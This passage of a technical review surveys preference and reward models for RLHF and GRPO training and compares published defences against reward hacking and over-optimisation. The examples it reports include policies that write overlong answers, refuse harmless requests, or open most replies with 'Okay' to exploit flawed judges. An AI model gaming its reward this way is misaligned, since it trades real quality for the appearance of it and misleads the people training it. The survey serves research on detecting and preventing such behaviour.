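The margin is the logarithm of the odds that i wins, so a margin of 0 means i has a 50% chance of winning. If b is 1 for every answer, the formula becomes $a_i - a_j$, which is the Bradley–Terry model with a as the score.

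When b varies, preferences between answers can form a cycle. Let A be (1, 0), B be (−0.5, 0.87) and C be (−0.5, −0.87). The margin of A over B is 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. The margins of B over C and of C over A are also 0.87. A therefore beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of 70%.

Larger versions give each answer several such pairs of numbers. Each pair is a dimension with its own margin, and the model adds up the margins using weights that can depend on the prompt.

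Zhang and colleagues tested this on four artificial datasets of circular preferences. In one, honest answers beat truthful ones, truthful answers beat helpful ones and helpful answers beat honest ones. The general model predicted every comparison correctly, while a Bradley–Terry model got 50% to 63% right. A ranking of three answers can match at most two of the three comparisons in a circle, so no score model could do much better. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the better of two answers, the gain was 7.4 points for a 2-billion-parameter model (74.9% to 82.3%) and 1.3 points for an 8-billion-parameter one (90.6% to 91.9%).

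It is less clear whether real preferences contain many circles. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that scores can represent majority preferences if and only if there are no circles. They also prove that a circle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows, if at least three people rank the answers at random under a standard probability model. But both results concern whether any circle exists, and if a thousand answers contained only one, scores could still predict nearly all the other comparisons.

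Circles also appear when each of several criteria counts as a vote. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared language models on measures such as accuracy, running time and output length, and found at least one circle in 51 of 57 exam subjects. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) traces apparent circles in language models' own choices to a mixture of consistent rankings, as with the three people above. These results do not show how often circles occur in the human comparisons used to train reward models.

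### From dimensions to rewards in a GRPO group

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, use a general preference model as the reward in GRPO. Their method, GPRL, turns its margins into one advantage per answer:

1. The policy writes G answers to a prompt, and the preference model turns each answer into its numbers.
2. In each dimension, GPRL averages an answer's margins over the other G − 1 answers.
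3. It normalises these averages within each dimension, as GRPO does with rewards.
4. It adds up the results. The design allows a different weight for each dimension and prompt, but the main experiments set all the weights to 1.

In this invented example, a group has four answers and two dimensions. One dimension happens to track length and the other accuracy, although real dimensions have no labels.

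| Answer | Average margin, length | Average margin, accuracy | Advantage if margins are added first | Advantage in GPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.06 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| 3 | −0.20 | 0.06 | −0.32 | 0.89 |
| 4 | −0.60 | −0.02 | −1.44 | −1.79 |

The length margins vary ten times as much as the accuracy margins. If the margins are added first, the answers rank by length, with the longest first. GPRL gives both dimensions equal influence, so the longest answer's low accuracy cancels its advantage in length. The drawback, as with near-ties in ordinary GRPO, is that small differences in accuracy count just as much when they are only noise.

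With one dimension, GPRL has nothing to combine and becomes ordinary GRPO with the average margin as the reward. Umer and colleagues call this equivalent to training on a Bradley–Terry reward, but that is true only if b is the same for every answer. Otherwise one dimension is enough to represent a cycle like the circle above, which a Bradley–Terry reward cannot do.

GRPO cannot make much use of circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In a group with one of each, every answer's win and loss cancel out, so all average margins are zero and the policy learns nothing. If A appears twice, C's average margin is +0.29 and B's is −0.29, which moves the policy towards C. Once C is common, B gets the positive reward. The update favours whatever beats the most common answer, so training can also cycle through the three answers.

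### What the experiments compared

Umer and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model and a three-dimensional general preference model, each with 8 billion parameters, on the same human and synthetic comparisons. The policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained for three epochs with groups of eight answers and a KL coefficient of 0.01. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo judges 805 answers against its own, and the benchmark corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. MT-Bench and WildBench also use language models as judges.

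Three methods in the table do not use GRPO. SimPO is a variant of DPO without a frozen reference model. SPPO trains in rounds on win rates, and GPO, from Zhang and colleagues, does the same with margins.

| Method | Reward model | AlpacaEval win rate, length-controlled | Average length | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | none | 44.70% | 1,825 | 8.03 | 37.05 |
| SPPO | Bradley–Terry | 42.55% | 1,948 | 8.02 | 36.14 |
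| GPO | general | 38.98% | 3,249 | 8.03 | 35.98 |
| GRPO | Bradley–Terry | 41.92% | 1,893 | 7.69 | 35.41 |
| GPRL | general | 56.51% | 1,600 | 8.33 | 37.98 |

GPRL came first on every benchmark and produced the shortest answers. On a fourth benchmark, Arena-Hard, it won 1.3% of comparisons and GRPO won 0.8%, but with 500 prompts the difference is two or three answers. On AlpacaEval, the gain over the untrained policy was 34 points for Llama-3 and 11 points for the stronger Qwen3-8B.

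Further runs show where the 14.6-point lead over GRPO came from:

| Version | AlpacaEval win rate, length-controlled | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a Bradley–Terry model | 41.92% | 1,893 |
| GPRL with one dimension | 44.21% | 1,738 |
| GPRL with three dimensions, normalised together | 52.34% | 2,104 |
| GPRL with three dimensions, normalised separately | 56.51% | 1,600 |

Normalising the three dimensions together amounts to adding their margins and running GRPO on the total, because the average margins in each dimension always sum to zero. This version still reduces each answer to one number within its group, but it accounts for 10.4 of the 14.6 points. As with Pref-GRPO, most of the benefit seems to come from using a different judge. Normalising the dimensions separately added the other 4.2 points and made the answers 24% shorter, so its clearest effect was on length.

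That effect matters because general preference models had encouraged long answers before. Zhang and colleagues trained policies with SPPO and GPO, using reward models of two sizes. In all four comparisons after three rounds, the policies trained with the general model had a higher raw win rate than those trained with the Bradley–Terry model, but they also wrote longer answers and had a lower win rate after the correction for length.

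Scoring a group takes one run of the frozen preference model per answer, about as many as an ordinary reward model needs. The comparisons afterwards are simple arithmetic, so GPRL avoids the quadratic growth in model runs that a pairwise judge requires. Umer and colleagues trained on one machine with eight H100 GPUs.

### Does GPRL resist reward hacking?

The experiments had no gold reward, so the evidence consists of answer length and how the win rate changed over longer training. Umer and colleagues also added a monitor that tracks each dimension's share of the variation among answers. If one share grows too far beyond its starting value, a controller reduces that dimension's weight and strengthens the KL penalty. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval with the larger preference model:

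| Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 49.74% | 55.92% | 52.84% | 51.46% | 47.82% |
| On | 49.83% | 53.96% | 56.51% | 56.84% | 56.47% |

GPRL over-optimised like an ordinary reward model when run without the controller, so using several dimensions did not prevent over-optimisation. The win rate levelled off when the controller was added. A developer who knew to stop the uncontrolled run after two epochs would have come within a point of the best result.

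The controller's rule does not easily explain its effect. The controller acts only when the drift measure exceeds 0.2, and the uncontrolled run ended its third epoch at 0.11, yet the controlled run was 3.7 points ahead by then. Raising the threshold to 0.4 should have made the controller act even less, but that run scored 55.62%, 2.8 points above the run with no controller. Drift may have briefly spiked during training, or some of these gaps may be due to chance. The uncontrolled run led by 2 points at epoch 2, which suggests that chance differences could be about that large.

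Umer and colleagues also offer a proof that GPRL can reject an answer that improves in one dimension and gets worse in the others. The proof requires the weighted losses to exceed the weighted gain, and in that case any weighted sum would also fall, including a single score. Normalising each dimension separately does limit how much one dimension can contribute, to 2.65 in a group of eight. But it cannot help with a quality that no dimension measures, and Umer and colleagues acknowledge that it would amplify any bias in the preference model.

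### The price of learning each pair separately

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, argue that the extra freedom of a general preference model can leave more error for a policy to exploit. Their toy example has one prompt and K possible answers, and people label every pair n times. It assumes that each answer i has a true score $r_i$ and that i beats j with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + r_i - r_j$.

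One way to estimate these chances is pair by pair, taking the share of the n labels that favoured i. Another is to estimate each answer's score from all its comparisons,

$$\hat{r}_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j \neq i}\left(\text{share of labels for } i \text{ over } j - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

and then predict each pair from the two scores. With eight answers and 100 labels per pair, the pair-by-pair estimate uses 100 labels, while each score draws on 700.

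With M = K(K−1)/2 pairs, the largest error over all pairs stays, with probability 1 − δ, below

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2M/\delta)}{2n}} \quad\text{pair by pair, and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{2(K-1)\log(2K/\delta)}{nK^2}} \quad\text{through scores.}$$

The pair-by-pair limit is larger by a factor of order √K. For n = 100 and δ = 0.05, it is 18.7 percentage points against 11.2 with eight answers, and 23.8 against 4.9 with 64. A policy can therefore exploit larger errors when the judge learns each pair separately.

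In this example the actual errors differ too, which the upper limits alone do not prove. When K answers are evenly matched, the typical error of a pair-by-pair estimate is √(K/2) times as large as the other estimate's, or twice as large for eight answers.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that a true score exists. If the answers form the 70% circle described earlier, every estimated score tends to zero and the score model predicts 50% for every pair, which is 20 points off however many labels people provide. By the same formula, about 60 labels per pair guarantee with 95% confidence that the pair-by-pair estimate is more accurate.

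The example also uses a table of separate estimates, unlike general preference models. The models in both papers turn each answer into a few numbers, 6 in GPRL and 16 in the experiments by Formenti and colleagues, so every comparison of an answer informs the predictions for its other pairs. Their penalty should therefore be smaller than √K, though the toy example doesn't show how much smaller.

### Answers that nobody compared

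A policy can also produce answers that the training comparisons never covered. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) shows why the usual remedy, assuming the worst about such answers, can fail when the preference model doesn't assign scores. If people always prefer A to B and nobody has compared either with C, a cautious score model gives C a low score, and the policy avoids it.

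A cautious preference model has to allow for both C beating A and A beating C. If the policy always writes one of them, an opponent can write the other and, in the worst case, win every time. The policy's safest choice is to write each half the time, which guarantees it a 25% win rate but means that half its answers are C, which nobody has judged.

Gupta and colleagues fix this by limiting the opponent to answers that the training data cover well, which makes A the best choice again. In tests on summaries and helpful replies, with a Gemini model as judge, their method P3O did not over-optimise during long training. Neither did a simpler version that uses scores, so the right kind of caution seems to matter more than whether the reward model gives scores. Nash-EMA, an existing method that uses a preference model without this caution, matched them on helpfulness only by writing much longer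 and odder replies.

### Searching for the judge's mistakes

Formenti and colleagues propose finding comparisons that the preference model gets wrong, so that people can label them. They trained five general preference models on separate data, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model, as the gold judge. Two policies of 1.5 billion parameters then play a game. The Leader answers a prompt, and the Follower reads that answer and writes another to make the five models disagree as much as possible. The Leader learns to write answers that make it hard for the Follower to cause disagreement.

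Disagreement among the five models was a useful but imperfect warning of errors. On held-out comparisons, their average prediction was wrong 8% of the time in the tenth where they disagreed least and 41% of the time in the tenth where they disagreed most. Closeness of the average to 50% was a simpler and better warning, with an error rate of 47.5% in the tenth closest to 50%. It would be a poor objective for the game, though, because the Follower could reach exactly 50% by copying the Leader's answer.

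After training, 33.7% of the policies' comparisons exceeded a disagreement threshold, up from 10% before. The share that both exceeded the threshold and contained an error rose from 4.4% to 9.6%.

Those figures count errors per comparison generated, but human labels are the scarce resource. Of the trained policies' comparisons that passed the threshold, 29.7% contained an error. The share for the untrained policies was about 44%, if a tenth of their labelled comparisons passed, as in the larger sample. The untrained policies also had a higher overall error rate, 34.3% against 19.4%. A labeller would therefore have found more mistakes by generating extra comparisons with the untrained policies and checking those with the most disagreement.

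Formenti and colleagues did not retrain the preference models on the comparisons they found, so the experiment does not show that doing so reduces over-optimisation. The search also takes about 560 network passes per training step, 320 of them through the preference models.

### When comparisons add information

Comparing answers directly adds information when preferences are cyclic (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), or when the judge notices something by reading two answers together that it would miss in one. A developer can test for this by training a score model and a general preference model of the same size on the same data and checking both on held-out comparisons. A gain of 7 points, as with the 2-billion-parameter models, is a reason to try the general model. A gain of 1 point is a weak reason, especially with GRPO, which averages out most of the effect of such cycles.

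As in the Cambridge experiment, though, held-out accuracy poorly predicts how a judge behaves under optimisation, since the general models that encouraged longer answers were more accurate. A general model's extra freedom is most likely to add exploitable error when a single score would have been enough, when each answer has few comparisons, or when the policy moves far from the answers that people judged. In those cases a score model makes better use of the same labels.

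## Tests of several defences in one setting

The experiments on ensembles, win rates and general preference models used different policies, data and judges, so their gains cannot be compared. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 tested ensembles and other defences on the same models and data. Each study also introduced its own method, which ranked first overall. The researchers had less at stake in how the older defences ranked, so those rankings are better evidence than the new methods' leads.

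### Ensembles, WARM, ODIN and InfoRM against one opponent

For each token, every layer of a language model turns one vector of numbers into another. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a layer's energy loss as the sum of the absolute values of the numbers entering it minus the same sum for the numbers leaving it. The last layer's energy loss rose steadily during PPO, and it rose most in answers that GPT-4 flagged as reward hacking, for example because they refused harmless requests or repeated one idea at length.

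Their method, EPPO, measures the starting model's energy loss on each prompt in advance and deducts

$$\eta\,\left|\Delta E_{start} - \Delta E_{policy}\right|$$

from the reward, where η sets the strength of the penalty. A KL penalty charges for every change in the probability of a token, whereas EPPO lets the policy change its wording as long as the last layer behaves much as before. The researchers also prove a limit on how much an answer can depend on its prompt, which tightens as energy loss rises. They acknowledge that beyond a certain threshold the limit loosens again, so the theory does not cover the most extreme cases.

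The policy was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and the tasks were dialogue and summarising Reddit posts. The rival defences included ensembles of five reward models combined by the mean, the worst-case rule or the variance penalty, and a WARM model that averages the weights of six reward models. Every reward model started from a fine-tuned copy of the policy's network, so each had about 8 billion parameters, far more than those in the Cambridge experiment.

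Two other defences, ODIN and InfoRM, change how a single reward model is trained. ODIN (2024) corrects only for length. It trains two orthogonal heads, one of which absorbs the preference for long answers and is discarded before policy training. InfoRM compresses each answer into 128 numbers and is trained to keep information that predicts the human choice and discard the rest. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), a longer account of InfoRM by several of the same researchers, Miao, Ding and colleagues argue that ensembles do not address the underlying problem, which is that reward models learn features unrelated to preference. They also found that reward-hacked answers lie far from ordinary ones in the compressed space, so a developer can penalise that distance during training or stop training when too many answers become outliers.

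GPT-4 compared each rival method's answers with EPPO's, judging every pair twice, once in each order. The table gives EPPO's lead, which is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost, so a smaller lead means a stronger rival.

| Rival | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue | AlpacaFarm instructions | Summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | 19 | 28 | 14 | 13 | 19 |
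| ODIN | 50 | 22 | 40 | 9 | 30 |
| WARM | 45 | 42 | 34 | 20 | 35 |
| Single model with KL penalty | 48 | 25 | 31 | 39 | 36 |
| Ensemble, worst case | 33 | 50 | 22 | 38 | 36 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 49 | 52 | 28 | 16 | 36 |
| Single model with length penalty | 60 | 34 | 42 | 24 | 40 |
| Ensemble, mean | 55 | 55 | 41 | 32 | 46 |
| Untrained policy | 63 | 58 | 48 | 72 | 60 |
| Single model, no defence | 69 | 68 | 56 | 53 | 62 |

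The ensembles clearly helped, but a well-chosen KL penalty did as well as the best of them with only one reward model. The cautious rules did better than the mean, as they had under PPO in Cambridge, but neither was best on every test. Of the three rules, the worst-case rule lost the least on the dialogue and instruction tests and the most on summaries. ODIN came close to EPPO on summaries, where over-long answers are a common form of reward hacking, but did much worse on helpful dialogue.

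The comparison may understate how well ensembles work. The researchers apparently ran them without a KL penalty, although Coste and colleagues had found that ensembles still need a small one under PPO. The table omits that combination, which worked best in the Cambridge experiment. The researchers also compared the other methods only with EPPO, not with one another, so their ranking assumes that a policy that loses narrowly to EPPO would beat one that loses badly.

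The researchers also tuned the methods unevenly, trying eight strengths for their own penalty, five for the KL penalty, three for the ensembles' variance penalty and one setting each for ODIN and InfoRM. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two human annotators also preferred EPPO, but they compared it only with the KL and length penalties, so the ranking of the ensembles depends on GPT-4's judgements alone. The researchers used InfoRM, their own earlier method, to look for reward hacking in the ensemble policies. Its plots showed fewer outliers for the ensembles than for an undefended reward model, but more than for EPPO.

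In the same study, InfoRM with EPPO beat InfoRM alone by an average of 30 points, compared with 19 for EPPO with an ordinary reward model. The benefits of a better reward model and a penalty during policy training can therefore add up.

### A reward model that reports its own uncertainty

An ensemble needs several models because a single score doesn't show how reliable it is. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead gave one 8-billion-parameter Llama model two heads, which predict the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution of possible scores. The probability that one answer beats another is the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over draws from the two answers' score distributions.

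Training on this average favours wider distributions when the model is often wrong. Suppose the better answer has a mean score 1 point below the worse one. With no spread, the model gives the correct choice a probability of 27%. If the gap between the scores has a standard deviation of 2, the probability rises to about 35%, so the training penalty falls. When the model ranks a pair correctly by the same margin, the same spread lowers the probability from 73% to 65%, so training favours narrower distributions.

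The method, called PURM, doesn't use σ directly as the measure of uncertainty. It uses the overlap between an answer's distribution and those of other answers:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sqrt{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}}{s}\; e^{-d^2/(4s^2)}$$

Here d is the gap between the two means and s² is the sum of the two variances. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for well-separated ones. PURM averages this overlap over up to a million answers from earlier in training and subtracts ten times the average from μ.

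Under this definition, two answers that both have a σ of 1 have an overlap of 0.88 when their means are 1 point apart and 0.14 when they are 4 points apart. An answer that scores far above all the others therefore counts as certain and avoids most of the penalty, even though exploited errors produce unusually high scores. The penalty on such an answer can be large only if the reward model also gives it a wide distribution. The overlap also compares answers to different prompts, even though the zero point of the scores is arbitrary for each prompt.

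PURM nevertheless did best in the experiment. The researchers used PPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy, and GPT-4o mini compared the policy's answers with GPT-4o's. Before PPO, the policy won 14.6% of comparisons. The table gives each policy's highest win rate, the training step at which it reached that rate, and each reward model's accuracy on RewardBench.

| Reward | RewardBench accuracy | Step of highest win rate | Highest win rate |
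|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 82.9% | 640 | 49.1% |
| Ensemble of five, mean | 84.8% | 896 | 47.0% |
| Ensemble of five, worst case | 82.4% | 896 | 50.3% |
| Ensemble of five, variance penalty | 84.0% | 896 | 47.8% |
| Multi-head model (BRME) | 81.4% | 832 | 40.7% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 576 | 49.2% |
| PURM | 84.2% | 960 | 54.7% |

The policy kept improving for 40% longer with the ensembles than with a single reward model, but its peak was no higher. Although the mean ensemble was the most accurate on held-out comparisons, the policy trained on it peaked lower than the one trained on the single model. The policy trained on the multi-head model had the lowest peak of all, whereas the Stanford group had found that three heads did about as well as three full models.

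The ensemble's disagreement was also a poor warning. It was about the same on ordinary chat as on unfamiliar data, such as mathematics, legal questions and Japanese text, while PURM's uncertainty was much higher on the unfamiliar data. When the researchers reversed a growing share of the training labels, PURM's uncertainty rose until half were reversed and then fell. This is the correct behaviour, because labels become consistent again when most are reversed. The ensemble's disagreement did not follow this pattern. However, five networks trained on the same noisy labels can agree on a score even when people do not, so the second test measures something ensembles were not designed to detect.

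PURM's higher win rate is more convincing than its later peak. All the steps in the table are multiples of 64, which suggests that PURM peaked only one evaluation after the ensembles. The researchers chose PURM's penalty weight by comparing policy-training runs, but took the ensemble's weight of 0.5 from earlier work on much smaller models. They report no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much the results vary by chance.

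*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy with a 3-billion-parameter reward model and used a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. A plain Gaussian reward model, which predicts its own spread, matched an ordinary one in best-of-n but deteriorated quickly under PPO through reward hacking. The paper's own variants, which add two anchors to the training of the reward model, stayed stable. Predicting a distribution therefore does not by itself protect a policy, and PURM's result may depend on how it turns the distribution into a penalty.

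### Checking which way an update points

A reward model does most harm when it puts an answer on the wrong side of its group's average, because training then makes a bad answer more likely. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measure how easily this could happen. Their method, SignCert-PO, takes the vector h that the reward model computes for an answer just before the final score, and asks how far the weights of the last layer would have to move before the answer's advantage changed sign. The distance is

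$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar{h}\|}$$

where $A_j$ is the answer's advantage without division by the standard deviation and $\bar{h}$ is the average vector for the group. The distance is small if the advantage is small or if the answer looks very different from the rest of its group. The method multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where ε is a threshold.

Suppose one answer has an advantage of 2 and lies 4 units from the group's average vector, while another has an advantage of 1 and lies 1 unit away. Dividing each advantage by the number of units gives distances of 0.5 and 1. With ε = 0.6, the multipliers are −0.2 and 0.4, so the advantages become −0.4 and +0.4. Training now discourages the first answer, although the reward model scored it higher than the second. Developers set ε by choosing what share of answers they are willing to have their updates reversed.

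Ono and colleagues compared four defences with Dr.GRPO, which is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Their experiments used the gold-model design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. The ensemble had three members and subtracted a penalty for their disagreement. BSPO restricts the policy to answers that the starting model could plausibly have written. AdvPO estimates uncertainty from the last layer of one reward model and needs that model's training data. The table gives the share of prompts on which the gold judge preferred the policy's final answer to a reference answer.

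| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Dr.GRPO, no defence | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble of three | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
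| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

The ensemble did worse than no defence in all four summary tests, and with the smallest policy it did worse than the untrained policy. On AlpacaFarm it undid most of the damage from over-optimisation but barely improved on the untrained policy. These are the worst results for ensembles in any of the studies. Ono and colleagues had used smaller reward models in the ensemble than in the other methods, to keep the total size similar. When they replaced its 410-million-parameter members with 1-billion-parameter ones in the first test, the result was still only 5.9%.

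Other choices may have hurt the ensemble. Coste and colleagues found that four members did noticeably better than three. Ono and colleagues list the settings they searched for every other method, but none for the ensemble's penalty weight. They also wrote their own versions of BSPO and AdvPO because they found no public code, and these may perform worse than the originals. For every method, they chose the settings that scored highest with the gold judge on the evaluation prompts, which a developer without a gold judge could not do.

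The undefended policy was also better at its peak than at the end of training. On summaries with the smallest policy, it peaked at 55.8% and fell to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and finished at 60.0%. A developer who stopped each run at its peak would therefore have gained 6 points from SignCert-PO instead of 39. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, SignCert-PO also collapsed, so it does not replace the KL penalty. Its advantage shrank when the reward model was trained on more comparisons.

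Two other judges, GPT-4.1 Nano and Google's Gemma 3, gave different win rates on the same test but ranked the methods they compared in the same order. With Gemma as judge, the win rate was 3.5% for the ensemble, 13.3% for the undefended policy and 43.7% for SignCert-PO.

### Penalties written while the policy trains

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) cites ensembles but does not test them. Its method, Dynalize, looks for hacks by reading the answers, so it could catch an error that every member of an ensemble makes.

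Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers, each labelled as having a positive or negative advantage. It looks for undesirable habits in the rewarded answers and writes at most one new penalty, such as one for asking several questions at once. A smaller judge then checks every answer against the list of penalties. Each habit it finds lowers the answer's reward by 0.5 points. The method drops a penalty once the policy no longer triggers it.

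The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on clinical counselling and creative writing, and measured real quality with separate benchmarks. Dynalize slowed the decline in quality on both but didn't remove it. On the counselling benchmark, which runs from 1 to 6, training on the reward model alone peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 over the last 50 steps, while training with Dynalize peaked at 3.92 and averaged 3.84. In creative writing, scored from 0 to 100, the undefended policy fell from 58.9 to 56.0 and Dynalize from 62.1 to 60.8.

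Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies ended up beginning with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic" regardless of the prompt. One such reply is harmless, so a reward model that scores answers separately cannot detect the repetition. The policy's reasoning developed similar patterns, though the reward model never scored it.

GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, which could favour Dynalize. On counselling, two other judges scored the same conversations and also put Dynalize ahead, by 0.46 and 0.64 points over the last 50 steps, compared with 0.45 from GLM 5.2.

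Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 comparisons in which the preferred answer avoided the discovered habits, retrained the model and trained a new policy against it. The reward model's accuracy rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%, and the new policy mostly exploited different habits. Ono and colleagues had more success by retraining their reward model during the run, on the policy's latest answers, every 100,000 samples. This raised the undefended policy's final win rate from 21.0% to 57.6%, and adding SignCert-PO raised it to 62.3%. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but retraining a reward model as the policy changes addresses errors that a single repair beforehand would miss.

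### What the defences cost

Only Ono and colleagues timed the defences. Their figures in the table are for the 1-billion-parameter policy on eight GPUs, where a step without any defence took 7.54 seconds.

| Defence | Reward models to train | Extra work during policy training | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 5 | Four more scores per answer | None given |
| Ensemble of three small models | 3 | Two more scores per answer | 7.48 s per step |
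| WARM | 6 | None | None given |
| ODIN or InfoRM | 1 | None | None given |
| EPPO | 1 | Sums over the policy's last layer | None given |
| PURM | 1 | Arithmetic on stored scores | None given |
| BSPO | 1 | A changed training procedure | 9.92 s per step |
| AdvPO | 1 | An uncertainty estimate | 10.93 s per step |
| SignCert-PO | 1 | Arithmetic on the reward model's last layer | 7.47 s per step |
| Dynalize | 1 | One judge call per answer, plus the penalty writer | None given |

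The ensemble of three took no longer than a single model because its members had about 1.2 billion parameters in total. Ono and colleagues note that full-size members would need more memory. Sun and colleagues estimate that their ensemble of five 8-billion-parameter models uses five times as much compute as PURM, but they timed neither. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that judging every answer adds overhead. Their 200-step run, with 512 answers per step, needed about 102,000 judge calls.

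### No direct test of ensembles against win rates

No published study appears to compare an ensemble with pairwise win rates by training the same policy on each, with the same data and judge. The three ensemble comparisons use only scores as rewards, and the studies of win rates compare them with scores from one judge at a time. Yang and colleagues, for example, tested tournaments and full pairwise comparison against several kinds of absolute score, but not against an ensemble.

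Wang and colleagues come closest to comparing several reward models with win rates, in their run that added CLIP to HPSv2. But CLIP and HPSv2 measure different qualities, and Pref-GRPO also used a stronger judge, so its lead over that run does not show how win rates would compare with several similar reward models.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using a generative reward model, a language model that writes its judgement, to compare each answer with an anchor answer. In GRPO, these pairwise verdicts worked better than pointwise scores, which spanned only about a quarter of the available range within each group. They also worked better than the judge's preference logits, its raw numerical confidence in a choice, which gave nearly the maximum reward for trivial differences. The judge was biased towards one position, so the model's developers kept the order the same for all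 answers to a prompt. This cancelled the bias within each group without a second round of judging.

The developers had to subtract a length penalty from the win-rate reward because the judge favoured long answers. An early version of their training recipe peaked and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. The final version kept improving, and its predicted win rate of 56.5% over another model, GLM 5.2, was close to the 56.3% from human raters.

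A direct test of ensembles against pairwise win rates would be practical, because with groups of eight a pairwise judge needs fewer calls than an ensemble of five, although each call covers two answers. A fair test would also include a single pointwise model and win rates computed from the ensemble's mean score, to separate the effect of extra models from the effect of ranking. It would need a better ensemble than those in the three comparisons, whose members all started from the same pretrained network. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows how to build one with little compute, by starting each of five members from a different small public model, such as DistilBERT or ELECTRA. Google's results suggest that such variety would help, though models this small may be too inaccurate to judge a strong policy.
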